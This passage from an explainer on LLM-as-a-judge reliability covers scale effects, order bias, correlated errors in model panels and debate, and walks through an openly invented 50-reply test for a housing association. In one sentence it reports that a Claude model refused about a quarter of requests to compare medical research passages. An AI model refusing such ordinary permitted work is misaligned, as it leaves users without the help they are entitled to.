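Results also depend on how the model receives the texts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent Claude Haiku 4.5 the summaries through agent software, in batches of 50, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A judge tested on one text at a time may be much less consistent when it receives many at once.

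#### Scales and instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 120 setups, combining ten recent models with four rating scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. The models rated about 500 sentences on how toxic or how positive they were, and 10 to 15 people had rated each sentence. After the ratings were converted to a scale from 1 to 7, a setup's average typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points.

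Changing only the scale had a much larger effect, moving a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from a scale from −3 to 3, probably because the models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Without that scale, the choice made an average difference of 0.07 points. Ratings on the finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, were slightly closer to the human ratings than those on the coarser ones. This is consistent with *JudgeSense*, because a finer scale can produce more changes but smaller ones. Testers should therefore measure how far ratings move as well as how often.

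In a second task, the judges checked a model's answers to 600 difficult questions against the correct answers. The instructions affected the judges' strictness more than their accuracy. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81% of the judges' errors with minimal instructions and 52% with detailed ones. Asking the models to reason more made no difference. The choice of model mattered most. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two setups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

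The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy on this task, but that figure is partly circular. For most answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct verdict to be the one that at least 90% of the setups chose, so a mistake shared by nearly all the models would have counted as correct.

### Swapping the order

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge that ignored order would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.4 percentage points of that and GPT-5.4 within 8.3. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 19.2 points, so one position won about 69% of the time. It was also among the most repeatable judges in the study, with a reliability of 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position.

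A judge that favours neither position overall may still change many verdicts when the order is swapped, because it may favour the first text in some pairs and the second in others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on pairs designed to mislead them. Swapping the order changed 14.7% of verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, a recent Chinese model, and 32% from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Some of these verdicts might have changed on a repeat with the same order, though the low temperature should have limited this.

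More capable models tend to be steadier, but a newer release isn't always an improvement. Among the eight judges Yang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones changed far fewer verdicts. But the rate of changed verdicts stayed between 11.7% and 14.7% across successive MiniMax releases, and none was significantly more accurate than the one before. In Norman and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 was further from an even split than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. That comparison may be unfair because the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning.

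### Testing a judge on 50 texts

Good results on someone else's texts are a poor guide to how a judge will do on new ones. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on one of Norman and colleagues' datasets and 20th on another. A small test on texts like those the judge will handle is more informative.

Suppose a housing association wants a chatbot to check whether replies to tenants are polite enough to send. With made-up results, a test could go like this:

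1. **Collect texts and human verdicts.** The association takes 50 old replies, and three colleagues independently mark each one "send" or "revise". They all agree on 35 replies and split two to one on 15. The majority would send 30 and revise 20.
2. **Hide the author and the owner.** The tester removes names and doesn't mention who wrote the replies or what result would be welcome.
3. **Fix the question and the scale.** The tester settles on one question with two possible answers, "send" and "revise", before seeing any results.
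4. **Repeat.** The tester asks about every reply twice, each time in a new chat with memory off. The verdict stays the same for 46 of the 50.
5. **Reword.** A colleague confirms that a second version of the question means the same. With this version, 43 verdicts match the first run.
6. **Swap.** The tester sorts the replies into 25 pairs and asks which reply in each is more polite. The winner stays the same for 24 pairs on a repeat, but for only 17 when the order is reversed.
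7. **Compare with people.** The chatbot's first verdict matches the majority of colleagues on 41 replies, including 32 of the 35 on which they all agreed.

The tester should count refusals separately from verdicts, because ignoring them could make a judge look better than it is. In *JudgeSense*, one Claude model refused about a quarter of the requests to compare passages from medical research.

#### Reading the results

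Rewording changed three more verdicts than repetition did, a difference of 6 points, which is too small to show that wording matters. If, for example, five verdicts stayed the same only when the prompt was repeated and two only when it was reworded, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

The effect of order is clearer. In seven pairs, the chatbot picked the same winner when the comparison was repeated, but not when the replies were in reverse order. If no pair showed the opposite pattern, with the winner changing on a repeat but not on reversal, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. The association should not rely on this chatbot's verdict on two replies if it has compared them in only one order.

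The chatbot matched the majority on 82% of the replies, but that isn't comparable with how often two colleagues agree, because a majority is steadier than one person. The fair comparison is with each colleague separately. Any two colleagues agree on all 35 unanimous replies and, on average, on a third of the 15 split ones, which makes 40 of 50. The chatbot matched the majority on 32 unanimous replies and 9 split ones. When it sides with the majority on a split reply, it agrees with two colleagues of the three, and otherwise with one:

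32 + 9 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 40

So the chatbot agrees with a colleague as often as the colleagues agree with one another, on 80% of replies.

But the association shouldn't start using the chatbot on the strength of that figure. With 50 texts, the 95% interval around the 82% runs from 69% to 90%. Narrowing it to about 5 points either way would take roughly 230 texts. The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose seven of the nine mismatches are replies the colleagues would revise but the chatbot would send. The chatbot then misses 7 of the 20 impolite replies, or 35%, with an interval from 18% to 57%, so it could miss more than half of the replies it is meant to catch. The tester should also read the three replies on which the chatbot contradicted all three colleagues, since those are most likely to be plain mistakes.

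The same method works for authorship if the texts have a known origin instead of human ratings. But 50 texts are too few to show that false accusations are rare. If 25 are human-written and the chatbot flags none of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be about 12%.

#### When the model changes

The association should keep the 50 replies and run them again whenever the provider changes the model. Suppose the new version matches the majority on 44 replies instead of 41. The useful comparison is between the replies that only one version got right. If the new version alone was right on nine and the old one alone on six, two equally accurate versions would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time, so the result is not good evidence that the new version is more accurate.

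Fifteen of the 50 verdicts changed, so the association's monthly figures from before and after the update may not be comparable.

### What makes a judge steadier

Explicit criteria are the easiest remedy. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, detailed instructions with examples brought toxicity ratings closer to the human ones, largely by keeping the judges from misreading the −3 to 3 scale. The instructions made almost no difference to ratings of how positive a sentence was, where the judges already agreed closely with people. But criteria can't make a judge detect what it would otherwise miss. Even with a checklist, GPT-5 passed more than a third of the failures in its own programs.

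Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces the effect of chance. Spreading the same number of requests over several wordings is better because it also averages out the effect of wording. Neither helps much when the judge makes the same mistake each time. On Yang and colleagues' misleading pairs, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

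Asking in both orders stops a text from winning just because of its position, but it doesn't always produce a winner. Feng and colleagues collected four votes on each pair, two in each order. At temperature 0, Qwen's votes split evenly between the two answers 39% of the time. In 905 of the 929 such ties across their experiments, all four votes went to whichever answer came first. A user who gets opposite verdicts in the two orders should treat the texts as tied, or ask a person.

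#### Panels of different models

Asking several different models helps less than the number of models suggests, because they tend to make mistakes on the same texts. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time. Some of those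 sentences were ambiguous enough to divide people too, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%), and on three other datasets the best member beat it. A panel can still be useful, because a user without an answer key doesn't know which model is best. The judges averaged about 67.5% individually, so the panel was a safer choice than a model picked at random.

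Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the other. GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3% and 68.0%. Each test had only 300 to 400 pairs, so some of these differences may be chance.

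Panels of models seem more useful for scores than for yes-or-no verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models' ratings cut the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. That is close to the reduction of about 42% expected if the models' biases were unrelated and centred on zero. Averaging helps because some models consistently rate too high and others too low, so their errors can cancel. It can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for polished prose.

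#### Debate

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose sharply from the first round to the last, by 31.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B paired with GLM-5.1. When the judges were similar in strength, accuracy rose by at most 5 points.

The large gains may have causes other than the exchange of arguments. The software recorded any unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for the first text and didn't save the original replies, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from correcting such failures. The weak judge may also have adopted the strong one's verdict. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so a user with access to the stronger model would have gained nothing from the debate.
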